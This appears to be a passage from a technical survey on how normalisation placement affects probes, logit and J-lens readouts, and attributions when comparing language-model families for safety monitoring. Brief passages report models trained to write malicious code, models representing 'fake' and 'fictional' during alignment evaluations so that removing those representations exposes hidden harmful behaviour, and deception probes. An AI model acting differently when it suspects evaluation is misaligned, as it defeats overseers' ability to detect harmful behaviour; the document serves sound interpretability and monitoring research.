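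$$\|B(x_i-x_j)\|^2\approx\text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j$$

Joining the closest points then gives a predicted tree, and the score is the share of true links that the tree recovers. As with a classifier, the only effect of normalisation that remains is the division by each word's own spread, because the shift cancels in the subtraction and $B$ can absorb the gain and the centring.

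The best raw probe scored 0.7755, at checkpoint 16, and the best normalised probe scored 0.7741, at checkpoint 15. The difference is about 47 links out of roughly 33,700 in the development set. Across all checkpoints, the normalised probes scored 0.0050 lower on average. The two kinds of probe differed by more than 0.015 only at the deepest checkpoints, where the raw vectors grow sharply.

This is good evidence that the choice hardly matters for syntax in GPT-2-base, but much weaker evidence about safety probes. GPT-2-base is a small model from 2019, and Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe per checkpoint, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between training runs. Also, a structural probe compares words within one sentence, whereas a deception probe compares tokens from different conversations against a single threshold. If conversations differ in the typical length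 of their vectors, the division could make more difference to the deception probe.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to monitoring. It probes code-writing diffusion models to predict whether a program will pass its tests. These models revise a partly masked text over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. From before to after the final normalisation, the AUROC of a probe on the final block's output rose from 0.684 to 0.698 in LLaDA-flash and from 0.609 to 0.633 in Stable-DiffCoder. The AUROC had peaked at an earlier layer in both models, at 0.800 and 0.730, so normalisation recovered only a small part of the late decline. In a third model, DiffuCoder, it fell from 0.838 to 0.816 after normalisation. These are point estimates from 53 problems for each of the first two models and 19 for the third, too few to show whether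 probing works better before or after normalisation.

The DiffuCoder figure was also calculated in a different order. Miglani and colleagues averaged the vectors over the response's tokens and then normalised the average, whereas for the other two models they normalised each token's vector first. Suppose a response has two tokens, with vectors (20, 0) and (0, 2). Their average is (10, 1), which RMSNorm turns into about (1.41, 0.14), so the first token almost entirely determines the result. Normalising first gives about (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), which average to (0.71, 0.71), so both tokens contribute equally. Many deception probes average over a response, and an evaluator who saves only the average of the raw vectors cannot later calculate the average of the normalised ones.

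Whether a linear probe absorbs the gain also depends on how its weights are set. A probe whose weights are fitted freely can absorb it. The main probe in this study instead used a difference of means, the average activation of passing programs minus that of failing ones. This method doesn't absorb the gain, even though suitable weights exist. The gain multiplies each coordinate once in the probe's direction and again in the vector being scored, so a coordinate with a gain of 2 counts four times as much as it would with a gain of 1.

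### When the readout is frozen

All these probes used weights or directions computed separately before and after normalisation. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, kept the readout fixed. They passed the intermediate states of two small models, T5 and GPT-2, through existing decoders and measured how often the correct token came out. For T5 this was the token at the same position, and for GPT-2 the next one. Accuracy dipped shortly before the end, at layer 5 of 6 in T5 and layer 10 of 12 in GPT-2, as if the models lost information there and then recovered it.

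When Du and Ma checked their code, they found that the last point on each curve was measured after the model's final normalisation and the earlier points before it. They reran the test on 128 new texts per model, with the decoders still frozen, and rescaled the same states in different ways. The table gives the percentage of correct tokens.

| State | Raw | One scale for the whole text | Each token divided by its own size | Model's final normalisation |
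|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, after block 5 | 78.82 | 64.90 | 99.97 | 100.00 |
| T5, after block 6 (the last) | 61.77 | 27.03 | 99.91 | 100.00 |
| GPT-2, after block 10 | 22.54 | 22.54 | not run | 25.94 |
| GPT-2, after block 12 (the last) | 12.49 | 12.49 | not run | 38.58 |

At T5's last block, the final normalisation raised recovery by 38.22 points (95% interval 37.57 to 38.88). The information was already present before normalisation, but in a form the decoder couldn't use.

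In T5, dividing each token by its own size accounts for almost the entire improvement. Using a single scale for the whole text made things worse, probably because the tokens differ too much in size for one scale to suit them all. Before the final normalisation, the median token in a text had a root-mean-square size of about 86, while the 99th percentile was about 3,500.

GPT-2's improvement has a different source. Its decoder is a plain matrix with no offset, so multiplying a token's vector by any positive number multiplies all the word scores equally and leaves the top word unchanged. That is why the second column matches the first, and dividing each token by its own size would have given the same numbers again. The 26 points at the last block must therefore depend on the centring, the gain and the shift, which are the parts that a retrained probe could have learned. (The division does play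 some role once there is a shift, because it determines how much the shift counts.)

A frozen probe can misclassify raw vectors that a retrained one would separate. Suppose a positive case is (30, 10) and a negative case is (10, 30). RMSNorm turns them into about (1.34, 0.45) and (0.45, 1.34), and a probe with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -0.9$ scores them at +0.44 and −0.45. On the raw vectors, the same probe gives 29.1 and 9.1, so it classifies both as positive. Retraining on the raw vectors fixes this, for instance by changing $b$ to −20. The positive case scores higher even without retraining, so the AUROC would not reveal the mistake.

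Du and Ma did not retrain the decoders in this test, so the 38 points measure a mismatch between decoder and input and provide little evidence about what a newly trained probe would find. Normalising does not always help, since applying GPT-2's final normalisation after block 5 lowered recovery from 11.64% to 7.15%. Du and Ma describe the follow-up as exploratory because the odd curves prompted it.

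### The last entry in the list

The mistake is easy to make with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use. The library can return a model's hidden states as a list, with the embedding first and then one entry per layer. For GPT-2-base this makes 13 entries, numbered 0 to 12. Entries 0 to 11 are raw, but Du and Ma found that entry 12 is identical to the model's final output, after normalisation. It is easily mistaken for the raw output of the twelfth block, which isn't in the list. T5 behaves the same way.

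Hugging Face's *Model outputs* (release 5.10.2) describes the entries of `hidden_states` as the hidden states "at the output of each layer". This is misleading for the last entry in GPT-2, which has also been normalised. According to the page, `hidden_states[-1]` may differ from the separate output `last_hidden_state` because some models normalise or otherwise process the latter, but it doesn't list those models. In a pre-norm model, the last entry is normalised if it matches `last_hidden_state`, as in GPT-2, and probably raw if it differs.

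The library's list of hidden states can distort a comparison across families. In BERT, every layer's entry is taken after a normalisation, so a plot of probe scores by layer compares the same kind of vector throughout. In GPT-2, only the last entry is normalised, so a jump or dip there may have nothing to do with the last block. Even an apparent finding about the activations themselves could be an artefact of the list. Aparin and Gaintseva report that vector lengths vary least after the last block in all seven models. A last entry that the library had already normalised would produce much the same pattern, so any result of this kind should be reported with the exact point where the vectors were read.

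A reliable method is to attach a hook to each block, which is a small function that copies the block's output as the model runs. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) collected its activations this way. To check the last entry of the list, the evaluator can pass the last block's hooked output through the model's final normalisation and compare the result with that entry. Du and Ma did this, and the two matched exactly in every text they checked. It also helps to state clearly where the activations were read. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (2026) specifies that it read the output of each sampled block in Qwen2.5, EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1, before the final normalisation.

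Other libraries make different choices. Modular's *ReturnHiddenStates*, which documents a setting in the company's own model library, lists separate options for every token's hidden states with and without the final normalisation. Suppose a team trains a last-layer probe on the last entry of Hugging Face's list and deploys it in a system that supplies the unnormalised vector. The frozen probe now receives the wrong kind of input, like the decoders in Du and Ma's test, even though the model hasn't changed.

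### Penalties and feature scaling

Retraining removes this mismatch, but the training procedure can make scale matter again. An activation vector may have thousands of coordinates, while a probing dataset may have only a few hundred examples. As *RAPTOR* (2026) explains, some set of weights will then often separate the training examples perfectly, and without a constraint the fitting procedure can keep enlarging those weights indefinitely. The usual remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the quantity that training minimises:

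$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

If every activation becomes $c$ times larger, a probe can make the same predictions with weights $c$ times smaller, which reduces the L2 penalty by a factor of $c^2$. The same regularisation strength $\lambda$ therefore constrains a probe less where the vectors are longer. In GPT-2-XL, the residual stream grows nearly fivefold between layers 5 and 41, so a fixed penalty on a probe trained on raw vectors would be about 25 times weaker at the later layer. The same code would also regularise probes differently across two model families whose activations differ in size.

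The penalty also favours coordinates that vary more. If one coordinate varies by about 100 and another by about 1, a weight of 0.01 on the first has the same influence as a weight of 1 on the second, but its share of the penalty is ten thousand times smaller. A penalised probe on the raw stream will therefore tend to rely on a few high-variance coordinates, whether or not they carry the best signal.

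The common solution is to standardise the features by replacing each coordinate $x_j$ with $(x_j - m_j)/s_j$, where $m_j$ and $s_j$ are that coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the training examples. LayerNorm also subtracts a mean and divides by a spread, but it computes them over the coordinates of one token, while standardisation computes them for one coordinate over many examples. The first coordinates of (2, 0) and (20, 0) have a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 9, so standardising them gives −1 and +1. The two vectors remain distinct because standardisation puts the coordinates on a common scale without removing the information about each vector's length.

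Since $m_j$ and $s_j$ are fixed after training, a probe can absorb them. *RAPTOR* gives the conversion back to raw coordinates:

$$w^{\text{raw}}_j=\frac{w_j}{s_j},\qquad b^{\text{raw}}=b-\sum_j w^{\text{raw}}_j m_j$$

Papers differ in whether they standardise activations before probing. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier probing work did not, and found that the variances of coordinates can differ substantially between layers. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), which looked for misaligned reasoning in a model that reasons in vectors instead of words, standardised its features, as did *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026). These three papers set $C$, the inverse of the penalty's strength, to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, so even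 "standard" penalised probes can differ tenfold in this setting.

When a probe is applied to new data, the activations must be normalised with the mean and standard deviation of the probe's training set. *Temporal Preference Concepts* saves these values to disk with each probe for this reason, and *Ulterior Motives* applies the training set's values to its transfer set. Computing new values from the test data would change the probe and could hide a real shift in the activations.

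Scale still matters when the penalty is left out. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates* trained its probes without one, using Adam at a fixed learning rate for 50 passes through the data. Adam changes each weight by a similar amount per step whatever the size of the activations, but the same change moves the score further when the activations are larger. After 50 passes, a probe on large activations may therefore be closer to fully fitted than a probe on small ones. This could also explain part of the gap that Vigneaux and colleagues found at the deepest checkpoints, since they too used Adam with the same initial learning rate throughout.

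Standardising the activations on both sides of the normalisation makes them easier to compare because it removes the effects of the learned gain and shift. The gain multiplies a coordinate and its standard deviation by the same factor, so it cancels, and subtracting the mean removes the shift. The remaining differences are the division by each token's own size and, in LayerNorm, the centring. An evaluator who has saved the raw vector for each token can fit a standardised probe on each side, with the same penalty, to see whether vector length matters for her model and label. If the scores differ by much more than they do between repeated training runs, the description of the result should state which side the probe used.

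## Do readouts into words work the same way in every design?

A readout into words reuses the model's own output matrix and final normalisation, which fit the vectors at the end of the network. This makes it less adaptable than a probe, which can be trained on vectors from the point where it reads. How well the readout works on a vector from the middle of the network depends on what the later layers would have done to that vector, which differs between designs.

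### The logit lens as a deletion

To apply the logit lens, take the residual stream $h_\ell$ at one token after layer $\ell$, pass it through the model's final normalisation, and multiply the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{scores}(h_\ell)=W_U\,N_{\text{final}}(h_\ell)$$

A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, turns them into probabilities.

In a pre-norm model, the stream at the end is the stream at layer $\ell$ plus every later update:

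$$h_{\text{final}}=h_\ell+\sum_{k\,\text{after}\,\ell}u_k$$

The pre-norm logit lens shows exactly what the model would predict if all its later sublayers wrote nothing. Every later update $u_k$ would then be zero, so the final stream would be $h_\ell$. Sandmann and colleagues start from this equivalence, which goes back to earlier work on lenses.

Suppose the stream at layer $\ell$ is (3, 1), the later updates add up to (−2, 4), and the vocabulary has two words, "yes" with the vector (1, 0) and "no" with (0, 1). With RMSNorm and gains of 1, the logit lens turns (3, 1) into (1.34, 0.45) and ranks "yes" first. The full model ends at (1, 5), which becomes (0.28, 1.39), and ranks "no" first. The later layers may have changed the prediction from "yes" to "no", or the first coordinate may stand for something else at layer $\ell$ that later sublayers convert. The logit lens gives the same result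 in both cases.

The same algebra applies to output norm and double norm, because both add their updates to the residual stream without rescaling it. With RMSNorm and no learned shift, a sublayer output of zero is still zero after normalisation. The logit lens therefore has the same definition in OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 as in Llama 3, though its readings may not be equally easy to interpret.

### A logit lens for post-norm models

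In a post-norm model, the plain lens no longer matches deleting sublayer outputs, because it skips the normalisations that remain after the deletion. Without the sublayer's output, the update $h\leftarrow N(h+F(h))$ becomes $h\leftarrow N(h)$, which still normalises $h$ and reweights its coordinates by the learned gains.

If the (3, 1) from earlier passes through two later normalisations, each with gains of 0.5 and 1.5, the first produces (0.67, 0.67) and the second (0.5, 1.5). The plain lens favours "yes" by three to one, while the deletion favours "no" by three to one, even though no later sublayer has added anything. The chess network Leela has 15 layers with two normalisations each, so twenty normalisations remain after the fifth layer.

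Sandmann and colleagues' version of the lens deletes the later sublayers' outputs and keeps the later normalisations, but drops their learned shifts. A shift is a constant that a later layer adds on every square regardless of the board position, so keeping it would mix that layer's contribution into the reading. DeepNorm's multiplier $\alpha$ needs no special treatment because, once the sublayer outputs are deleted, it scales the whole vector and the normalisation cancels it. Leela uses all 64 squares to choose a move, so the lens passes all 64 vectors through the part of the network that ranks moves, whereas in a model that writes text it reads one token at a time.

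This made it possible to run a chess tournament in which each layer played its top-ranked move. The Elo rating rose from 351 for the bare input to 1,082 at layer 10, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The lens also revealed thousands of "forgotten puzzles", in which the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. In 63.4% of them, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention sublayer, so the last feed-forward sublayer must have lowered its rank.

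The later layers' readings increasingly favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations against that preference, the full network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports the lens readings, because the network could still act on the solutions the lens had found. Leela has no pre-norm version to compare against, so we don't know whether post-norm itself contributes to the overriding. The same repair should apply to BERT, but its success in chess doesn't guarantee that it will produce readable words there.

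### Methods that worked on one family

Some steering methods, which change a model's behaviour while it runs without retraining it, also build on the logit lens. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three such methods work on models beyond the few in the original papers. One of them, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. At each step, it uses the logit lens to find the earlier layer whose word probabilities differ most from the final layer's, then favours words whose probability has grown between that layer and the final one.

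Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models from the Llama 1, Llama 2, Llama 3, Pythia, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen 2 families. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy at picking the one true answer rose from 0.26 to 0.32 for Llama 1, the family in the original DoLa paper, and from 0.23 to 0.26 for Pythia. Mistral, OLMo and three of the four newer Llama models showed no gain, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.44 to 0.39. Part of the original improvement came from a scoring error that favoured longer answers. After they corrected it, Llama 1's score with DoLa on another TruthfulQA measure fell from 0.64 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 without DoLa.

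DoLa relies on facts emerging gradually over the layers. In the models Da Silva and colleagues plotted, the correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities until the same layer, where both jumped. Comparing the final layer with an earlier one then does little to separate the answers. Llama 1, 2 and 3 are all pre-norm, so the placement of normalisation cannot explain why DoLa substantially helped only Llama 1.

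Unlike the other models, Gemma 2 9B had a top word with a probability of nearly 1 in early layers. Da Silva and colleagues point out that Google trained this model to imitate a larger one, but the result could also be an artefact of vector length. Their printed formula for the logit lens multiplies the residual stream by $W_U$ without the final normalisation. For example, two words with scores of 2 and 1 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, but if the vector is ten times longer, the scores are 20 and 10, and the first word's probability is more than 0.9999. If their code also omits the normalisation, a long early vector would be enough to produce near-certainty.

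The other two methods use activation patching, which inserts a vector saved from one run of a model into another run. They aim to make a model do a task, such as giving antonyms, without the worked examples it would normally need in its prompt. The task vector method replaces the residual stream at one layer with the stream from a prompt that had examples. The function vector method sums the average outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention sublayer) and adds the result to the stream. Da Silva and colleagues tested up to 36 models from 14 families, counting generations such as Llama 1 and Llama 2 as separate families. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which patching recovered at least half, or at least 90%, of the model's accuracy with five examples.

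| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The best settings varied widely between models. For naming a country's capital, GPT-J needed only two of its 448 attention heads, while a Mistral model needed 128 of 1,024 before the function vector had any effect. Da Silva and colleagues also multiplied the function vectors by factors from 0.5 to 64, because a short vector may barely change a long stream. The best range of factors differed between models, as one would expect if stream lengths differ between families.

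They looked for a pattern in depth, width, vocabulary size, type of attention and several other features, and found none. They did not include the placement of normalisation among these features, but their results allow a rough comparison. OLMo 2 moved normalisation from the sublayer's input to its output, and function vectors worked about as well there as in the original OLMo. Function vectors worked unevenly in Gemma 2, and especially badly in its 27B model. Training data and much else changed too, so neither result isolates the effect of normalisation.

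### From the tuned lens to the J-lens

An early remedy for shifting coordinates was the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds a learned correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, before the usual readout:

$$\text{scores}(h_\ell)=W_U\,N_{\text{final}}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts a tuned lens's correction so that each layer's reading predicts the model's final output. Sandmann and colleagues object that this penalises middle-layer readings that differ from the final output. A tuned lens on the chess model Leela could therefore miss puzzles that the model solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output.

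The J-lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026, takes its correction from the model's own derivatives:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each coordinate of the final stream at token $t'$ changes when a coordinate at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ changes slightly. The average runs over every source token $t$, over that token and all later ones $t'$, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is one square matrix per layer, and the readout is

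$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, turns the J-lens into the logit lens. The J-lens also picks up words the model may produce further on, because the average includes later tokens. Averaging over prompts is meant to separate a general readiness to produce a word from the use of a concept in one context.

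Each model needs its own fit because $J_\ell$ summarises that model's later layers. The matrix for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and columns, while the one for Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so neither can be used on the other model. OLMo 2 7B is also 4,096 wide, but its coordinates have no fixed correspondence to Llama's. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a fine-tuned model should get a new fit, or at least a check that the old one still works.

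On Claude models, the J-lens surfaced some words that matter for safety, such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, and "fake" and "fictional" during some alignment evaluations. Removing the representations of "fake" and "fictional" could bring out harmful behaviour that had been hidden. The lens's readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the word the model is about to write, so abstract concepts show up mainly in a middle band. The lens is also limited to single-token concepts. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that the main findings held in several variants, including one that counted only the effect on the current token.

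The J-lens shouldn't need a separate repair for post-norm models, since its derivatives already pass through every later normalisation. However, the output of normalisation doesn't depend on a vector's length, so its derivative is zero along the vector's own direction. This affects only the copies that sublayers read in a pre-norm model, where the stream still carries the direction forward, but it affects the stream itself in a post-norm model. A component that most tokens share could then largely drop out of the J-lens's average. This follows from the calculus, but only a test on a model such as BERT could show how much it matters.

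### What the average keeps

An average of many Jacobians may not resemble any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show this for four open-weight language models, measuring from a layer halfway through to the last. They then ask which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they write the strength of the lens's response as a product:

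$$\|J_\ell v\|=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect that a push along $v$ has on the final stream. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ measures how far the effects at different later tokens point the same way, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ does the same for different contexts. Both run from 0 to 1. (Their average starts at the next token, whereas Anthropic's includes the current one.)

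Here is how three directions would compare if each affected a single coordinate of the final stream:

| Effect of a push along the direction | $a$ | $\rho_\tau$ | $\rho_c$ | Strength in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 at every later token in every context | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +3 and −3 at alternate tokens | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +3 in three quarters of contexts, −3 in the rest | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

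The second direction has three times the effect of the first but does not show up in the lens. This fits the J-lens's tendency to find words related to a document's topic. The topic influences many later tokens in much the same way, while a word's grammatical role matters for a few tokens and then changes. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens that favour fast-changing information instead.

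Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. In separate experiments, they varied how long each variable persisted, how fast it rotated through its states, and how often the context inverted its meaning. The strongest directions in the lens matched the variables in the predicted order, except in one of the training runs that varied rotation speed. The results were noisier when context inverted the meaning. They acknowledge that they tested the theory only on toy models, so its account of large models is still a hypothesis.

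If it does carry over, it complicates comparisons between families. If two models represent a concept equally well but one processes it differently from context to context, that model's J-lens will respond more weakly. The strength of the response also doesn't measure how much of the activations' variance a direction explains. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can explain almost none or almost all of it.

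### J-lens scores on open models

The J-lens has been applied to models other than Claude. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring interpretability results, hosts J-lens readouts for open models. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *RepBench*, fitting a separate lens to each of twelve open-weight models. They sorted texts from 337 public benchmarks into 94 categories, such as "formal mathematical reasoning". For each category, they chose three to eight English words in advance and kept those that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. They then picked the best word using all but one of the category's benchmarks and tested it on the one left out. The resulting AUC, the same measure as AUROC, shows how well the word separates texts in the category from texts outside it.

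The table shows six of the twelve models. The first three columns give the J-lens score at three relative depths. The fourth gives the best score when the lens could also use fragments of words, and the last gives the best score of a difference-of-means probe.

| Model | 25% | 50% | 75% | Best with fragments | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.624 | 0.661 | 0.687 | 0.653 | 0.823 |
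| Gemma-2-9B | 0.536 | 0.606 | 0.658 | 0.651 | 0.825 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.520 | 0.627 | 0.617 | 0.645 | 0.828 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.543 | 0.556 | 0.625 | 0.627 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.645 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 0.686 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.609 | 0.591 | 0.610 | 0.660 | 0.833 |

The J-lens's best score is higher on Llama-3.1-8B (0.687) than on the three Gemma models (0.658, 0.627 and 0.625). With the probe, the order of the four models is reversed, and the scores differ by only 0.011. Gemma's activations therefore distinguish the categories at least as well as Llama's, so the lens gap must come largely from the step that turns activations into words.

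Normalisation placement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scores differ just as much within one family. The smallest Qwen3 model scores 0.688 and the largest 0.610, a wider gap than between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B. Post-training seems to matter too. The original Qwen3-8B scores 0.675, compared with 0.616 for a version with the same architecture that was trained on another model's reasoning.

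Small differences between these scores mean little. RepBench's main results give the same Llama and Gemma models different scores at the same depths (0.699, 0.679, 0.640 and 0.630). The probe scores also differ between the paper's tables, with Gemma-2-9B's last layer at 0.825 in one and 0.792 in another, so the cause is probably the scoring, not the lens. Li and colleagues also chose the best depth after seeing the results, which tends to raise every model's score. Llama's lead over Gemma-4-12B also depends on depth, falling from 0.104 a quarter of the way through to 0.034 at the halfway point.

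The standard J-lens can read only words that are single tokens, so the words it can read depend on the model's tokenizer. A word that is one token in Llama may be two in Gemma. When Li and colleagues allowed word fragments, Llama's lead over Gemma-4-12B shrank from 0.060 to 0.008, and Qwen3-32B's score rose by 0.050. A safety ranking based on such scores would partly reflect differences between tokenizers. A fairer comparison would use only words that are single tokens in every model.

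Vocabulary size matters if the evaluator reports ranks. A word ranked 100th is in the top 0.3% of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens but in the top 0.04% of Gemma 2's roughly 256,000.

The texts may also not evoke the chosen words. One example under "uncertainty metacognition" is a school maths problem about the change from buying a pen and paper. A probe can learn whatever such texts have in common, but the J-lens scores well only if the texts activate a word for uncertainty. This may help explain why the J-lens averaged 0.662 over all twelve models and the difference-of-means probe averaged 0.814. It also limits what we can conclude about safety from the scores, because recognising a text from a deception benchmark is different from detecting that the model is deceiving someone.

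Li and colleagues fitted every lens on the same 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut to 128 tokens, so a difference in corpus cannot explain the gaps in their table. A difference in corpus could still affect comparisons with lenses from other work. According to Ostrow and colleagues, the lens keeps effects that are consistent across the fitting texts. Passages of 128 tokens contain no effects more than 127 tokens away, and a lens fitted only on Wikipedia may miss directions that matter mainly in code or conversation.

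The last step of the readout is the model's own final normalisation, whose learned gains differ between families. Suppose $J_\ell h_\ell$ is (3, 2), and "yes" and "no" from the earlier example have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). "Yes" ranks first if the gains are equal, but "no" ranks first if they are 0.5 and 1. An evaluator who leaves out the final normalisation in one model, or uses a generic version without the gains, can get a different word from the same activation. In multi-stream models, evaluators must also choose how to handle the streams. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Li and colleagues wrote a dedicated J-lens that follows its four streams, but gave the other readouts the average of those streams, so the J-lens and the other readouts were scored on different inputs.

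## Can contributions and directions be measured alike in every family?

Besides asking which words a vector is close to, an evaluator can use attributions to find which parts of a model wrote a signal into the residual stream, and compare directions to see whether two signals point the same way. Both methods can avoid the J-lens's dependence on the tokenizer, but they are sensitive to the sizes of vectors, which differ between families.

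### Adding up what each sublayer wrote

Attribution can go below the level of whole sublayers, to single attention heads. Head $i$ gathers information from other tokens into a short vector $z_i$, and a matrix $W_i$ turns this into a vector as wide as the residual stream. The sublayer's raw output is the sum of these vectors. In a pre-norm model, leaving out any learned offsets, the stream after $L$ blocks is therefore

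$$h_L=h_0+\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_i W_{k,i}\,z_{k,i}+m_k\Big)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's embedding and $m_k$ is the output of the feed-forward sublayer in block $k$. As with whole sublayers, a term's dot product with a direction $v$ is its contribution along $v$, so if $v$ is a direction for refusal, the list shows which heads and feed-forward sublayers wrote the refusal signal.

The contributions should add up to $v\cdot h_L$. Dividing their total by the measured value gives the reconstruction, which should be 1.

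In an output-norm model, the plain sum of the head outputs generally differs from what the sublayer adds to the stream, because the model normalises the sublayer's output first. Suppose two heads produce (4, 1) and (−1, 2). Their sum is (3, 3), which has a root-mean-square size of 3. A pre-norm model adds (3, 3) to the stream, but an output-norm model with gains of 1 divides the sum by 3 and adds (1, 1).

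The correction multiplies every head's output by the factor that normalisation applied to the sum. For coordinate $j$, with $x$ as the raw sum at this token,

$$g_j=\frac{\gamma_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2+\epsilon}}$$

In the example, the factor is 1/3, so the heads contribute (1.33, 0.33) and (−0.33, 0.67), which add up to (1, 1). The correction is exact because the root-mean-square size is a fixed number once the model has processed the token.

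Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes making this mistake on the 7B version of OLMo 3, which keeps OLMo 2's output norm. The contributions to a refusal direction gave a reconstruction of 3.05, which fell to 0.9999 with the correction. Llama and Qwen models, which are pre-norm, gave values near 1.0 without it.

The error also changed the relative importance of the components. The feed-forward share of the total rose from 0.23 to 0.384 after the correction, so dividing every contribution by 3.05 would not have fixed the error. If both figures are shares of their own totals, the plain sum had made the feed-forward contributions about 1.8 times too large and everything else about 3.8 times too large.

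The original quality check required a reconstruction of at least 0.90, so a value of 3.05 passed. Reblitz-Richardson now requires a value between 0.90 and 1.10. This check can still miss errors that cancel, such as an attention total that is 0.3 too high and a feed-forward total that is 0.3 too low. A stricter test is to compare each sublayer's corrected output with the update the model added.

The overshoot has been measured only in OLMo 3. The factor of three depends on that model's raw outputs and gains, so it could differ in another model with the same design. The block equations imply that Gemma 2 needs the same correction, because it also normalises its updates. In a post-norm model such as BERT, each contribution must also pass through every later normalisation.

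### Contributions and effects

A correct attribution may not predict the effect of removing a component. Removing the head that wrote (4, 1) from the output-norm example leaves a raw sum of (−1, 2), with a size of 1.58, so the sublayer writes (−0.63, 1.26). The first coordinate falls from 1 to −0.63, a drop of 1.63, although the head's corrected contribution was only 1.33. The two figures differ because removing the head also changes the number that normalisation divides by.

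Pre-norm models have this problem at the final normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much it matters in GPT-2. For a component's output $c$ and a final stream $r$, they compared two quantities:

$$\text{direct attribution}=N_{\text{cached}}(c)\,W_U,\qquad \text{direct effect}=N(r)\,W_U-N(r-c)\,W_U$$

Direct attribution reuses the divisor from the original run, while the direct effect recomputes it after removing $c$. Across all attention heads of GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average effect (95% interval 30% to 66%). So a reconstruction of 1.0 in a pre-norm model confirms that the contributions add up correctly, but individual contributions can still be poor estimates of effects.

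Baroni and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 models to run without LayerNorm's division. They replaced each token's own spread with a fixed average, one normalisation at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. The prediction loss of GPT-2 XL on filtered text rose only slightly, from 2.37 to 2.40. In the converted GPT-2 Small, the gap between attribution and effect was zero, as it must be when the divisor is fixed. A control model given the same amount of fine-tuning but with LayerNorm intact had a gap of 58%.

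Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching without running the model again for every insertion, by multiplying the difference between the inserted and original activations by the gradient of the output. Interpretability researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the method's error. On 480 prompts about who receives an object, however, Baroni and colleagues found an average improvement across layers of −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Other nonlinear steps in attention and the feed-forward sublayers probably cause most of the error, in which case choosing two families with the same normalisation would not remove it. The test covered only GPT-2 Small.

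### Directions and massive activations

Researchers usually take a concept's direction as a difference of means. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) subtracts the average activation on requests that a model complies with from the average on requests it refuses. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two such directions agree:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

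Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change it, so longer residual stream vectors alone don't affect the comparison, but one oversized coordinate can make it misleading. For example, the directions (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, though they share only their first coordinate. If that coordinate varies a hundred times as much as the others for reasons unrelated to either concept, the near-perfect agreement means little.

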